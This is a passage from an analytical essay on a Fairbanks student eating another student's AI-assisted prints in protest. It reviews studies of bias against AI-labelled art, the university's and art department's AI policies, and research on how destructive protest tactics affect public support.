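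*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people in total. In one, 119 people rated 28 pictures on a seven-point scale. Half were lesser-known works by established artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and the rest were AI pictures in the same styles. An AI label lowered the average score by 0.12 points for liking, 0.30 for skill and 0.45 for how expensive the picture seemed. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the human and AI pictures apart without the labels.

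Horton and colleagues collected those ratings in 2017 or 2018, when image generators were much cruder. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, used pictures from the far newer Gemini 3 Pro Image. Sixty-five people looked at 20 pairs of paintings, one in each pair labelled as human work and the other as AI work. On average, they rated how much they liked the paintings at 5.29 out of seven under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label.

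In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an apparently bigger effect among 60 Chinese students. Each painting kept the same label throughout the experiment, but people who had rated the paintings without labels scored the two sets about equally.

| Experiment | People | Pictures | Scale | d for liking | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellaiche and colleagues | 149 | 30, all AI | 1–5 | 0.17 | 0.61 (worth) |
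| Horton and colleagues | 119 | 28, half AI | 1–7 | 0.25 | 0.57 (expensiveness) |
| Wang and colleagues | 65 | 40, all AI | 1–7 | 0.42 | Liking only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 | 80, all AI | 1–9 | 0.73 | 0.92 (aesthetic value) |

The teams calculated d in different ways, so the table is not evidence that people have turned against AI art since 2023. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used a formula meant for two separate groups, although every student saw both labels. The usual formula for that design gives about 0.51 for liking in their experiment and 0.22 in Bellaiche's. Wang and colleagues also put the two labels side by side to make them as noticeable as possible, and accept that this probably widened the gap.

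*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on people's feelings and how much they liked a work (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it (26 studies). It also had a small effect on how they perceived basic features such as colour, though only six studies measured this. Results varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubts this bias is a fixed part of how people respond to AI art.

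Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the penalty for AI art was larger among older people, and larger online than in laboratories and galleries. Granger was 19 and in a gallery, so on both counts he was less likely than most people to mind AI art. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as a material. That presentation could provoke a stronger reaction than a work like Dwyer's would get from visitors who understood how he used AI.

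### What makes people harsher

PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes an experiment in which labeling a painting as AI-made reduced awe only among people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. Granger's remark that AI art has no substance because nobody made it suggests he holds a similar belief.

It is less clear whether general attitudes to AI also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that students who felt more positive about AI penalised AI-made images less, while Horton and colleagues found similar results whatever people felt about the technology. Both findings could be right for the people studied, since Zhang's 60 Chinese students may differ from Horton's several groups of American adults.

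Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of fear of losing work. They asked 120 students to choose between pairs of paintings for an illustration company considering buying an AI tool. Half the students read that the tool would help the company's artists, and the other half that it might replace many of them. Both groups favoured the paintings labelled as human, but those who had read about job losses chose the AI-labelled ones much less often (d = 1.26 for which painting they preferred). This difference may have had little to do with how the paintings looked to them. The instructions said that the company would consider cutting staff if the AI did well, so picking the human painting was also a way to protect someone's job.

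People's judgments also depend on whether they see AI-labelled and human-labelled work together. When Horton and colleagues showed each group only one kind of label, the AI label still lowered ratings for skill and expense, but no longer for qualities such as complexity and colour. They also found that a painting labelled as human work seemed more creative after an AI-labelled one than after another human-labelled one. In a sample of 709 people chosen to represent the US population, the average creativity rating rose from 4.95 to 5.14. A group show like the one in Fairbanks makes such comparisons likely, and Granger certainly made one. The comparisons probably counted against Dwyer and may have made his colleagues' work seem slightly better.

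The penalty also seems to depend on what people think about while they look. Wang and colleagues showed some students each picture for half a second while they kept a four-digit number in mind. Other students had at least five seconds and were told to consider the picture's meaning. The gap in ratings between pictures labeled human-made and those labeled AI-made was 0.11 points for the first group and 0.45 for the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty comes from how people interpret the pictures, not from how the pictures look.

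That is plausible, but they told the slower group to consider the "intended creative meaning". People who think a machine has no intentions would naturally rate its work lower after being told to look for them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of thinking about intentions.

People don't rate everything lower when it is credited to AI. Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate proposed uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Students who saw labels rated ideas credited to AI about as novel and useful as ideas credited to people. At least some of people's objection is specific to AI in art, which Granger also distinguishes from other uses of AI.

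### The effort heuristic

In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues coined the term "effort heuristic" for the tendency to value apparent effort. In their experiments, people judged a poem, a painting and a suit of armour, and they rated a piece more highly the more time and effort they thought it had taken. Effort influenced them most when quality was hard to judge. A visitor might likewise rely on a guess about effort when judging an unfamiliar installation of 160 small prints.

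In another of their experiments, Horton and colleagues asked people how long a painting had taken to produce. The average answer was about 36 hours when the painting was labeled as human-made and 18 when it was labeled as AI-made. In a sample of 527 people chosen to represent the US population, the AI label reduced the estimated time by 77% and the estimated price by 62%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether perceived effort fully explains why people rate AI paintings below human ones. They invented SuperPainter, an AI system that had supposedly cost 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. Sixty students rated its supposed work above an ordinary AI's for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy, but didn't like it significantly more. They still rated paintings labelled as human-made highest. The students also had reason to think that such an expensive system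 was better, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

In their second experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people how much effort they thought each picture had taken and how easily they could imagine a story in it. They estimated how each answer related to liking, holding the other ratings constant. Each extra point for effort went with 0.23 more points of liking when a picture was labeled as human-made and 0.11 more when it was labeled as AI-made. Each extra point for story went with 0.14 more points of liking under the human label and 0.23 more under the AI label.

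This suggests that Dwyer would gain more by helping visitors see the story in his pictures than by telling them how many hours he had spent. It is only a hint, though, because the participants were rating stories they had imagined themselves and were told nothing about an artist's life. People who already liked a picture may also have found it easier to imagine a story for it.

Bellaiche and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots producing it. Seeing art being made may soften people's judgments even when no person is making it. Dwyer's finished prints did not show visitors how the images were made.

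### Whether an explanation would have helped Dwyer

Wang and colleagues paired each picture with a text of about 30 words, similar to a gallery label, which they generated with GPT-4 and edited by hand. One text describes a figure alone in a snowy forest, with colours that "may evoke stillness or longing". Among the 60 people who saw no text, pictures labelled as AI-made scored 0.40 points lower for liking than those labelled as human-made. Among the 67 who read the texts, the gap was 0.12 points.

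The texts raised scores for AI-labelled pictures by about half a point, roughly twice as much as for human-labelled ones. They made people more interested in the pictures but did not clearly make the first impression more pleasant. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of earlier research, reports that background information about human art likewise adds more to understanding and interest than to pleasure.

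Dwyer's artist statement could have helped in the same way, but it was about himself and his illness. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided mentioning a maker and described only what a picture showed and might suggest. Dwyer's statement might have done more than their texts to persuade visitors that a person was behind the pictures, or less, because it drew attention to the AI. None of these experiments tested a true personal story about AI-made work, so the size of the benefit is a guess, and the statement could have influenced only the visitors who read it.

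In their last experiment, Horton and colleagues showed all participants a painting supposedly made by an artist called Avery Taylor "collaborating with an artificial intelligence program". On average, participants rated it less creative than a painting credited to a human alone and more creative than one credited to AI alone. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) likewise cites research in which viewers preferred human–machine collaborations to fully automated art.

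People credited Taylor with 54% of the work just after seeing an AI-labelled painting, but only 37% just after seeing a human-labelled one. Visitors to the Fairbanks show probably made the second kind of comparison, with human-labelled work.

It is also uncertain whether Dwyer's way of working would count as collaboration in this sense. Horton and colleagues compare writing a prompt to commissioning a painting, and patrons aren't normally called artists. By collaborators, Horton and colleagues meant artists who contribute skills of their own, and Dwyer may not have used many of his here.

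Dwyer might have got a warmer response if he had said less about the software. Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* quotes Horton on a colleague who began exhibiting machine-made works in 2016. Audiences found the works less interesting when the colleague gave the machine more credit, and responded better when he took more himself. Dwyer put ChatGPT in his title, which was honest and suited his subject, but it meant that everyone saw the pictures with an AI label.

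### Whether people can tell without a label

In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten invited readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. Twenty-four were well-regarded human works from the fifteenth century onwards, and 26 were AI pictures made by people who specialise in them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who got 60.6% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

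The organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, so people might do better with a random selection from the internet. But the tools have improved since 2024. Wang and colleagues tested 200 Gemini pictures on more than 240 people at a university, pairing each picture with a human painting and asking which one was made by AI. Participants knew that their pay depended on their accuracy, but for most of the AI pictures their guesses weren't clearly better than chance.

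People don't necessarily prefer human art to AI art, even when they can tell the two apart. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. One group chose the work they preferred and tended to choose the AI's. A separate group tried to identify the AI work and did better than chance.

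The blog's readers also named a favourite picture, which they judged to be human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was about the same whether a human or an AI had made the favourite. Recognising famous paintings can't explain this difference, because it was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

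People may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, but they found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with poems, even though the 230 participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. A rating one point higher, out of seven, went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the share of people who judged the poem human.

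Even people who disliked AI art often chose it without knowing. Among the 1,106 people who gave it the lowest possible rating "on an artistic level", 47% had an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those people thought a human had made it. Such mistakes may help a low opinion of AI art persist, because people who assume that every picture they love is human work will mostly recognise AI in the pictures they don't love. This couldn't have happened with *Shadow Searching*, because its title revealed the use of AI, but Granger might have judged the same prints differently under another title.

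### What surveys add

Chen and colleagues also report the blog readers' opinions of AI art in general "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). Of the 10,212 who answered, 33% chose 1 or 2, 24% chose 3, and 42% chose 4 or 5. These were volunteers who had just spent time on an AI art quiz, on a blog with many readers in technology, so they were probably friendlier to AI than the public.

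In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) got a much more negative response from 70 people, mostly students and mostly men, chosen because they regularly looked at digital creative work. Of these, 64.3% agreed that AI-generated art "feels like it's missing emotional depth or personal touch", 61.4% agreed that AI makes originality harder to value, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work.

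The wording probably raised those figures, because each statement about AI art was a criticism and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. Another question asked people to choose between human work with visible effort and AI work with no visible process, so it's unclear whether they were judging the maker or the effort. Sultana and colleagues also say that signs of effort improved opinions of AI work, but they don't report ratings of the same AI work with and without those signs. More usefully, they found that participants picked out videos of the process most often as a sign of effort, followed by the time spent and written explanations, while mistakes and changes mattered less.

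*Uneven automation*, an interview study from November 2026, includes 13 fine-art students, who found AI more acceptable for references, backgrounds or theory coursework than for a finished piece. One painting student said that even if other people never noticed the AI, the artist would know, and "I do not think it counts as your own". That is close to Granger's view, although the student was talking about personal standards, not what other people should be allowed to exhibit.

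None of these groups was a random sample or made up of working artists. They can show the range of opinion and the reasons behind it, but not what share of the public or of artists agrees with Granger. Horton's two samples chosen to represent the US population come closer to the public, but those participants rated individual paintings and weren't asked whether AI belongs in a gallery.

The surveys and experiments agree most closely about money. Most of Sultana's participants said they would pay more for human work. In Bellaiche's and Horton's experiments, labeling a picture as AI-made or human-made had its largest effects on what people thought it was worth. Both kinds of evidence rely on hypothetical purchases, in which participants spent no money.

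Nearly two-thirds of Sultana's participants agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth, yet people who don't know who made a picture often like AI images as much as human-made ones, or more. These findings are compatible if a question about AI art makes people think of companies, job losses and careless pictures online, while they judge a good unlabeled picture only as a picture. Granger saw both a particular set of prints and the words "ChatGPT Psychosis".

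### Why a low rating doesn't decide what is art

Rating a picture lower because it is labelled as AI-made is not necessarily a mistake, though researchers usually call it a "bias". Someone who values a picture partly as the work of another person loses something real when it turns out that software produced most of it. Bellaiche and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries, and few would call that irrational. Wang and colleagues also say that some people mark AI work down for legitimate ethical reasons, including the use of artists' pictures in training without consent.

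The label experiments therefore support Granger to the extent that it is normal to care who made a picture, and he could think less of Dwyer's prints without showing that they were ugly. The experiments don't support his claim that AI work isn't art, because people can dislike a work, or think it worthless, and still regard it as art. Popularity wouldn't prove Dwyer right either, since people can prefer a sunset to most paintings without thinking that the sunset is art.

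In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked 415 people directly whether each picture was art, and they could answer "no", "maybe" or "yes". People who saw only AI labels were less likely to say yes than people who saw no labels, but 87% of them still counted the vast majority of the pictures as art. The researchers collected those answers by 2018, before most people had used an image generator or heard of artists suing the companies that make these tools, and people may have become less accepting since.

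## What the student government and the art department decided

Granger said he was protesting "the school's AI policy specifically", but the University of Alaska Fairbanks had no single AI policy. Senior administrators had broadly welcomed AI in 2023 and left the rules to departments and teachers.

### The rules before the protest

In August 2023, days before classes began, the provost, Anupma Prakash (2023), asked teachers to explain to students their expectations about tools such as ChatGPT. She gave them sample syllabus wording from a wide range of perspectives and told them to use their own judgment. Three weeks later the chancellor, Dan White (2023), wrote that the university was "open to the use of AI" except where academic or research needs ruled it out.

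Parts of the university then took different approaches to AI. The communication department adopted an official policy, according to The Northern Light's *Faculty Alliance thought leaders forum focuses on artificial intelligence*. Hahn reports that in the College of Liberal Arts, which includes the art department, each teacher decided whether students could use AI in class.

The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Curriculum* page offers teachers three sample AI statements for their syllabuses. The strictest forbids AI, on the grounds that students should learn to research and write before adding such tools. The middle one forbids it unless an assignment allows it, in which case students must mark which parts came from AI, give their prompts and reflect on what they learned. The teacher fills in a blank for the maximum share of the work that AI may supply. The most permissive statement encourages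 students to use AI for their papers, provided they cite it and keep a copy of the conversation. All three were evidently written for papers and research, and none covers studio projects or exhibitions.

Granger had experienced this system in the scriptwriting class he dropped the previous autumn. He said the professor "heavily encouraged" students to use AI, which teachers were allowed to do. Hahn doesn't report the professor's side.

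So his underlying objection was to letting each teacher decide whether to allow AI. He had a point, because a student who wants to learn to write scripts without AI has to hope for a teacher who supports that. But this discretion also lets teachers ban AI, and a college-wide rule could prevent them from doing so.

The student was protesting AI use as the university was becoming more accepting of it. Hahn told KUAC that over the past year teachers' policies had begun to shift from forbidding AI to allowing it if students cited it. In September 2025 the Fairbanks campus hosted the university system's first statewide AI symposium, which representatives of Amazon, Google and Grammarly attended, according to the College of Indigenous Studies' *The Steambath Porch*. The system's technology office then issued guidance for employees and a list of approved products, announced in the University of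 Alaska's *New University GenAI policies and guidelines now available* (2025). Staff wrote the guidance for use in teaching, research and administration, and the announcement doesn't mention student exhibitions.

### The resolution of 20 January

Granger took his complaint to the student government, ASUAF, on the evening of his arraignment. He spoke as a guest near the start of the meeting. Wasilewski reports in The Sun Star that after his remarks, the senators drafted a resolution urging the art department to consider stricter policies on AI-generated artwork. They passed it before the meeting ended, a little over two hours after it began.

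The senators didn't have to vote so quickly, since that same evening they postponed one resolution until the following week and sent another to the finance committee. Wasilewski doesn't mention anyone speaking for Dwyer or the art department, so the senators may have heard only from Granger before voting.

Accounts of the senate's resolution differ. On the radio, Hahn called it a proposed resolution "to ban AI art in the department", although the senate had already voted. In her article, she wrote that the senate had unanimously passed a resolution "against the use of AI art". Wasilewski gave the mildest description, calling it a request to consider stricter policies. The senate chair, Bonnie Brennan, told the meeting that the resolution aimed to get the department to re-examine its policy. She said the senators wanted to start a discussion and build consensus, not to change the rules themselves.

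Wasilewski's account is probably the most accurate, although none of these reports quotes the resolution, and a chair can make a resolution sound milder than it is. He was reporting on the meeting itself, Brennan's explanation fits his wording, and both of the stronger descriptions come from Hahn. ASUAF's role is also to represent students, and it would have needed the department's agreement to remove any AI art from a gallery wall.

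The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators wanted a ban. A senator who liked Dwyer's pictures could still have voted to ask his department to review its rules.

Granger had asked for stronger policies across the College of Liberal Arts, but the senators' resolution addressed only the art department. One of his film professors taught the scriptwriting class he had left, so even a strict new art policy might not have applied to it.

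### The art department's policy

Hahn told KUAC that by late January the art department was writing its own statement. The department's *AI & Creative Work Policy*, dated February 2026, contains three short paragraphs of principles rather than rules.

Most importantly, the department separates pictures whose makers use AI as a "shortcut", to avoid doing the creative thinking and work themselves, from New Media Art, in which artists are "actively interrogating the systems and motives behind AI". This is a narrower use of the term than normal. New media art usually means art made with technologies such as video, computers and the internet, and much of it doesn't criticize the technology.

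Dwyer has a good case that his work was the kind of AI use the department approved, since his subject was what ChatGPT had done to him. A sceptic could argue that the pictures were more about Dwyer than about the systems or the companies' motives. Granger could add that they were a shortcut. The department's wording gives no way to settle that, because an artist can question AI in a picture made with a single prompt.

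The distinction conflates two tests: how much thought and effort went into an image, and what the image is about. Some work passes the first without attempting the second. Renbarger, the Nebraska student who turns AI pictures into collages and then paints from them, is hardly taking a shortcut, but the method doesn't require the finished painting to question AI.

The department also shares the concern about "the extractive and exploitative nature of AI", which is close to Granger's complaint that AI chews up other people's art. But it has no rule to address this concern, such as requiring students to use a model trained on licensed pictures or on their own work.

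The distinction between shortcuts and New Media Art also doesn't help with extraction. OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way whether the user admires the company or despises it. The department's best defence is that artists sometimes need to use a system to examine it, much as Dwyer did. That would justify some uses, but the artists whose work went into the training would still get nothing.

The department also argues that people have often resisted new methods before those methods became part of artistic practice. That is true of photography, but it is weak evidence about AI. Methods that artists rejected for good are easier to forget, which makes acceptance seem more common than it was. AI image generators also differ from cameras because they are trained on other people's art.

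#### The gallery and the promise of protection

The department calls the gallery "an intentionally experimental space" where students can test ideas and push boundaries. If that is right, hanging a work there needn't mean the department thinks it is good. Granger, though, treated a place on the wall as an honour that Dwyer hadn't earned.

The department's description is reasonable for a student gallery, but MFA candidates also hold thesis shows there, as Edler did that spring, and those shows count towards a degree. An experiment that nobody minds in a group show might deserve closer scrutiny when an examining committee has to judge it.

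The policy ends with the statement that students who take part in good faith deserve "protection, support, and thoughtful feedback, not censorship or silencing". "Censorship or silencing" could refer to a ban, what Granger did, or both. The department names neither student and doesn't say what protection would involve, such as someone to watch the gallery or money to replace damaged work.

Granger could claim some of that protection for himself. The department affirms students' right to "critically engage with the world around them", and he was doing that with AI. If he had stood in front of Dwyer's pictures with a sign, the policy would have supported him as much as it supported Dwyer. The policy is much harder to read as a defence of eating another student's experiment. The offer of "thoughtful feedback" is a better answer to his worry about criticism, because it implies that teachers can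 tell a student that an AI piece is lazy without taking it down.

#### What the department left open

The department doesn't say who decides whether a picture is a shortcut. It could be the student's teacher, a thesis committee or whoever runs the gallery, and they might disagree. The department also doesn't say what happens if a picture is judged a shortcut. The picture might get a low grade, be kept out of the gallery, or only attract some unfriendly comments.

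It is also unclear how the policy fits with teachers' discretion. A teacher who forbids AI in a beginning drawing class is presumably making an ordinary decision about what students need to learn, but a student could call the ban censorship and quote the department in support. The department could have settled the question with one sentence confirming that teachers may still set the rules for their classes.

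The policy's most serious omission is that it doesn't require students to say that they used AI, or how. A viewer usually can't tell from a finished print how much thought went into it, so whoever applies the department's distinction will need to know what the artist did, but the policy gives them no right to ask.

### How other departments and galleries handle it

Some art schools have much more specific policies. The School of Art, Design, and Art History at James Madison University in Virginia asks every teacher to include an AI policy in the syllabus and supplies a detailed model. The model policy defines AI broadly enough to cover Photoshop's Generative Fill, which adds AI-generated material to a photograph. Students may use AI for early brainstorming, mood boards and technical help if they acknowledge it. They may submit AI-generated images as final work only if the teacher has explicitly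 allowed it for that assignment, and they must label what the AI contributed. Submitting uncredited AI work counts as academic misconduct.

Dwyer, who named ChatGPT in his title, could probably have met those rules with a teacher's permission. The labelling requirement might have made him explain which parts of the pictures came from the software, so visitors would not have had to guess.

Dwyer's own campus has a stricter model. In its *Guidelines on the Responsible and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the UAF College of Business & Security Management asks teachers to classify each course as prohibiting AI, allowing it conditionally or broadly permitting it. Where AI is allowed, students must disclose how and how much they used it, and a teacher can demand a log of their prompts and the replies. A business student writing a report may therefore have to explain more about AI than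 an art student exhibiting in the gallery. In a note at the end, the college discloses that ChatGPT helped with the outline of the guidelines.

The art department would be unwise to copy all of this. For *Shadow Searching*, a full log could have included Dwyer's conversations with the chatbot during what he describes as a psychotic episode, and no student should have to hand those over to get a place in a show. For most purposes, a few sentences about which tools an artist used and what the artist did with the results would be enough, though the department would still depend on the artist's honesty. Under the business college's guidelines, the university won't find a student guilty of misconduct based on AI-detection software alone, because the software's reliability is unknown.

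Other universities also commonly leave the main decision to teachers, the arrangement Granger disliked. The James Madison teachers can each set their own policy, despite the detailed model. Faculty in the University of Washington's Division of Art History also give guidance course by course. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, syllabi range from banning AI to allowing it on assignments, according to The Daily Cardinal, the student newspaper. Heather Schatz, who teaches an introductory art course there, went through more than 600 student papers and came to treat vague phrases such as "colorful palette" as a sign of AI.

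Those rules are mostly about coursework, where a teacher knows the student and gives a grade. Galleries have to decide what to show to strangers, and two of them faced disputes in the summer of 2026. May (2026), in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*, describes how a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art split creative people "down the middle". In Massachusetts, Poli reports, Texiera removed her work in a dispute over the Deerfield Valley Art Association's policies on altered photographs. Having policies didn't prevent that dispute, so a clearer rule in Fairbanks wouldn't necessarily have prevented an argument, though it might have directed the argument at the people who made the rule instead of at Dwyer.

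### What the protest changed

The timing and contents of the art department's policy suggest that the protest prompted it. Granger ate the pictures on 13 January, the senators passed their resolution a week later, the department was drafting by the end of the month, and the policy is dated February. The policy also dwells on the department's gallery and promises to protect students from being silenced. A department writing general advice about AI would have had little reason to do either.

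The policy is marked "Updated February 2026", so the department may have revised an earlier version, although Hahn spoke of it "creating a statement". The department might also have written something that year without the protest. The University of Alaska Anchorage introduced AI requirements without a similar protest. Its faculty senate passed a resolution requiring teachers to address AI in their syllabi (the resolution's number suggests a date of 6 February). The university's *Syllabus Policy*, approved on 10 April, made this compulsory for every course.

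The protest most likely affected when the Fairbanks department wrote its policy and what it emphasised. Quintyne told The Alaska Current that the publicity put pressure on the university, and she was probably right, but the result was not what Granger wanted. He had argued that AI pictures shouldn't hang beside other art. The department had no reported rule on the matter in January, but now it had a written defence of showing at least some of them.

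Granger did get a concession from the department, which acknowledged that AI is extractive and set a standard, though a vague one, against using it to avoid creative work. A student who objects to an AI piece in the gallery can now quote that standard. No one can know whether he could have got more by going to the senators first. Destroying a student's work may have made it harder for the department to restrict AI art, since any restriction would have looked like a reward for the damage.

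Later changes in the university have been about planning more than art. Staff revised the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Syllabus Addendum* (2026), the standard text for all syllabi, on 29 July. It has no clause on AI, though it covers only non-academic matters, and it encourages students to work through ASUAF to help shape policies. In September the regents, who govern the whole university system, considered a broader proposal. Diep (2026), in *University of Alaska regents consider draft AI policy*, reported that it would require all three campuses to have an AI plan for students, faculty and staff. A campus could still preserve teachers' discretion by writing it into its plan.

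## Whether protest that damages art persuades people

Granger told Hahn that he wanted the attention of "the entirety of the college campus". Within a week, a Russian newspaper had contacted him. This wide attention doesn't show that the protest changed anyone's mind about AI in art.

### From the student paper to the foreign press

The coverage started with Hahn's first report in The Sun Star. On 19 January HENI reported that Granger was due in court the next day. By the 20th an Italian art magazine, presumably Finestre sull'Arte, had run the story, and Granger told Warren that friends he hadn't talked to in years were messaging him. NDTV carried it in India. Hahn, who was close to graduating, told KUAC that none of her earlier stories had spread like this. Her interviewer said people on the East Coast had been texting her about it.

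Nobody has published a figure for how many people read the coverage of Granger's protest. The only available number is for his own video, which had about 1,700 views in early March, according to KUAC. DW's *Museum climate protests spark debate on activism tactics* reports that a video of climate activists throwing soup at a Van Gogh drew almost 50 million views on Twitter. Granger was at a disadvantage because his video showed 21 minutes of chewing and he posted it more than a month after the news broke. Still, the protest was covered in several countries, so most of his audience probably read about the performance and never watched it.

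### What readers could learn from the coverage

To be persuaded by a protest, a reader has to learn what the protester wants, take the reason seriously and then think differently about the issue. Granger's choice of pictures made the first step fairly easy, because anyone who read that a student had eaten AI art in protest could guess what he was against. But he said his specific target was the university's AI policy, which the headlines in The Sun Star, NDTV and Finestre sull'Arte don't mention. Tangermann treated the act as a "startlingly literal example" of growing anger at generative AI, and so as a symbol of a much bigger dispute than the one in Fairbanks.

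The Augsburg Echo described a divided reaction online, but this is poor evidence that the protest persuaded anyone, because people on both sides may have held the same views before they heard of Granger. The publicity also helped Dwyer by spreading his warning about AI psychosis, which appeared in many of the same articles and so reached far more people than would have visited a two-week student show.

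Oscar Berglund, who studies civil disobedience at Bristol University, told DW that people who don't disrupt anything often aren't heard. That is a fair argument for seeking attention, but people can end up discussing the protest instead of its cause. A young person interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* said of activists who deface art that "people talk more about that than the actual cause". The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes a 2025 analysis of German news that found a similar pattern. Reports on Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, usually covered its demands, while reports on Last Generation, which blocked roads, were mostly about extremism and crime.

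### A banana, a tin of soup and an erased drawing

Many people had attacked, eaten or destroyed artworks in public before Granger. Three well-known cases differ from his in whether the artist agreed, whether the damage was reversible, and why the person targeted the work.

| Case | Did the artist agree? | Could the work be restored? | Why this work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors eat Cattelan's *Comedian* | No | Yes, with another banana | It was famous, and edible |
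| Activists throw soup at *Sunflowers* | No | Yes, glass protected the painting | It was famous |
| Rauschenberg erases a de Kooning drawing | Yes | No | He admired the artist |
| Granger eats Dwyer's prints | No | The display was, but those prints were lost | AI helped make it |

Rehs Galleries' *When Protest Becomes Criminal* (2026) compares the protest with the eating of *Comedian*, Maurizio Cattelan's banana taped to a wall, but notes that Dwyer's work "was not edible". The artist David Datuna ate the banana at a Miami Beach art fair in 2019 and, like Granger, called his act a performance. A student in Seoul ate another in 2023 and said he had skipped breakfast. Neither did much harm, because a buyer of *Comedian* gets a certificate and instructions, and has to keep replacing the fruit anyway. Dwyer's prints were also somewhat replaceable if he still had the image files. But he hadn't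 designed the work to have its parts replaced, and he had to put it back together himself.

In October 2022, two activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group campaigning against new oil and gas projects, threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery in London. The painting was behind glass (Common Dreams, 2022), but the soup damaged the frame. Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, counted 60 climate protests against artworks worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024. She borrows the term "art pseudo-vandalism" for them because the activists imitate an attack with washable paint or weak glue and leave the art itself unharmed. Granger shared their use of food and their wish for a reaction, but he damaged the art itself.

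Activists have a reason to choose famous works. University of Bristol's *Why climate activists keep targeting art galleries* argues that people wouldn't still be discussing the soup if it had landed on a lesser-known painting. Granger's protest drew attention even though hardly anyone outside Fairbanks had heard of *Shadow Searching*. The story spread because he ate the work and because it was made with AI.

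His target was also more clearly connected to his cause than the climate activists' targets were to theirs. On PBS's *Why activists are targeting famous art to protest climate change*, the climate scientist Michael Mann asked what Van Gogh had done to create the climate crisis. AI pictures are an obvious target for a protest against AI in art, but choosing them meant that the damage fell on a student instead of a national museum.

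Rauschenberg's erasure of a de Kooning drawing is the closest precedent for Granger's claim that destroying someone else's art can be art. Granger could also cite it in reply to the suggestion that he should have eaten his own pictures, since Rauschenberg first tried erasing his own drawings and decided that this wasn't enough. But de Kooning consented to the erasure and deliberately chose a drawing he would miss.

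### Experiments on extreme tactics

The best-known research on how the public reacts to such tactics is *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). It describes six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants read about protests over causes such as animal rights, abortion and Donald Trump, and the researchers varied how extreme the protesters' actions were. Actions counted as extreme if people saw them as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

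In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. Their earlier views made little difference. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

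Feinberg and his co-authors think observers first judge that the protesters have done something wrong, then feel less emotionally connected to them, identify with them less and so withdraw support. The experiments show fairly directly that the tactic lowers support. The order of the intermediate steps is less certain, because the researchers varied only the tactic and inferred the rest statistically from people's answers.

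Chewing up another student's work is extreme by this definition. The Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research suggests that protesters can soften the reaction by explaining themselves, for instance with signs about why their cause is urgent. Granger only gestured to bystanders. He explained himself well enough to Warren a week later, but by then many people had probably read only that someone had eaten an exhibit.

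The same article describes a pilot survey of 121 activists. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to use extreme tactics. The activists tended to expect such tactics to increase public support. Granger hoped only to reach more people, and his protest did reach them.

Newer experiments agree that extreme tactics hurt the protesters' image, but disagree about the cause:

- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme version could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of reduced support for climate action.
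- *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a 2025 experiment with a large US sample, compared a legal march with civil disobedience. People supported the activists less when they broke the law. Their support for the policy the activists wanted, an end to new oil and gas drilling, didn't change.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that tactics such as damaging infrastructure reduced support for the group and also for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the tactic, the bigger the drop.

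### Surveys on attacks against art

Few researchers have asked specifically about art. For *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, Patterson and Mann surveyed 1,031 US adults shortly after the soup protest about activists who shut down commuter traffic and damage art. Of the respondents, 46% said such actions decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, 13% said they increased it, and 40% reported no effect. Even among Democrats, more reported a decrease (27%) than an increase (21%).

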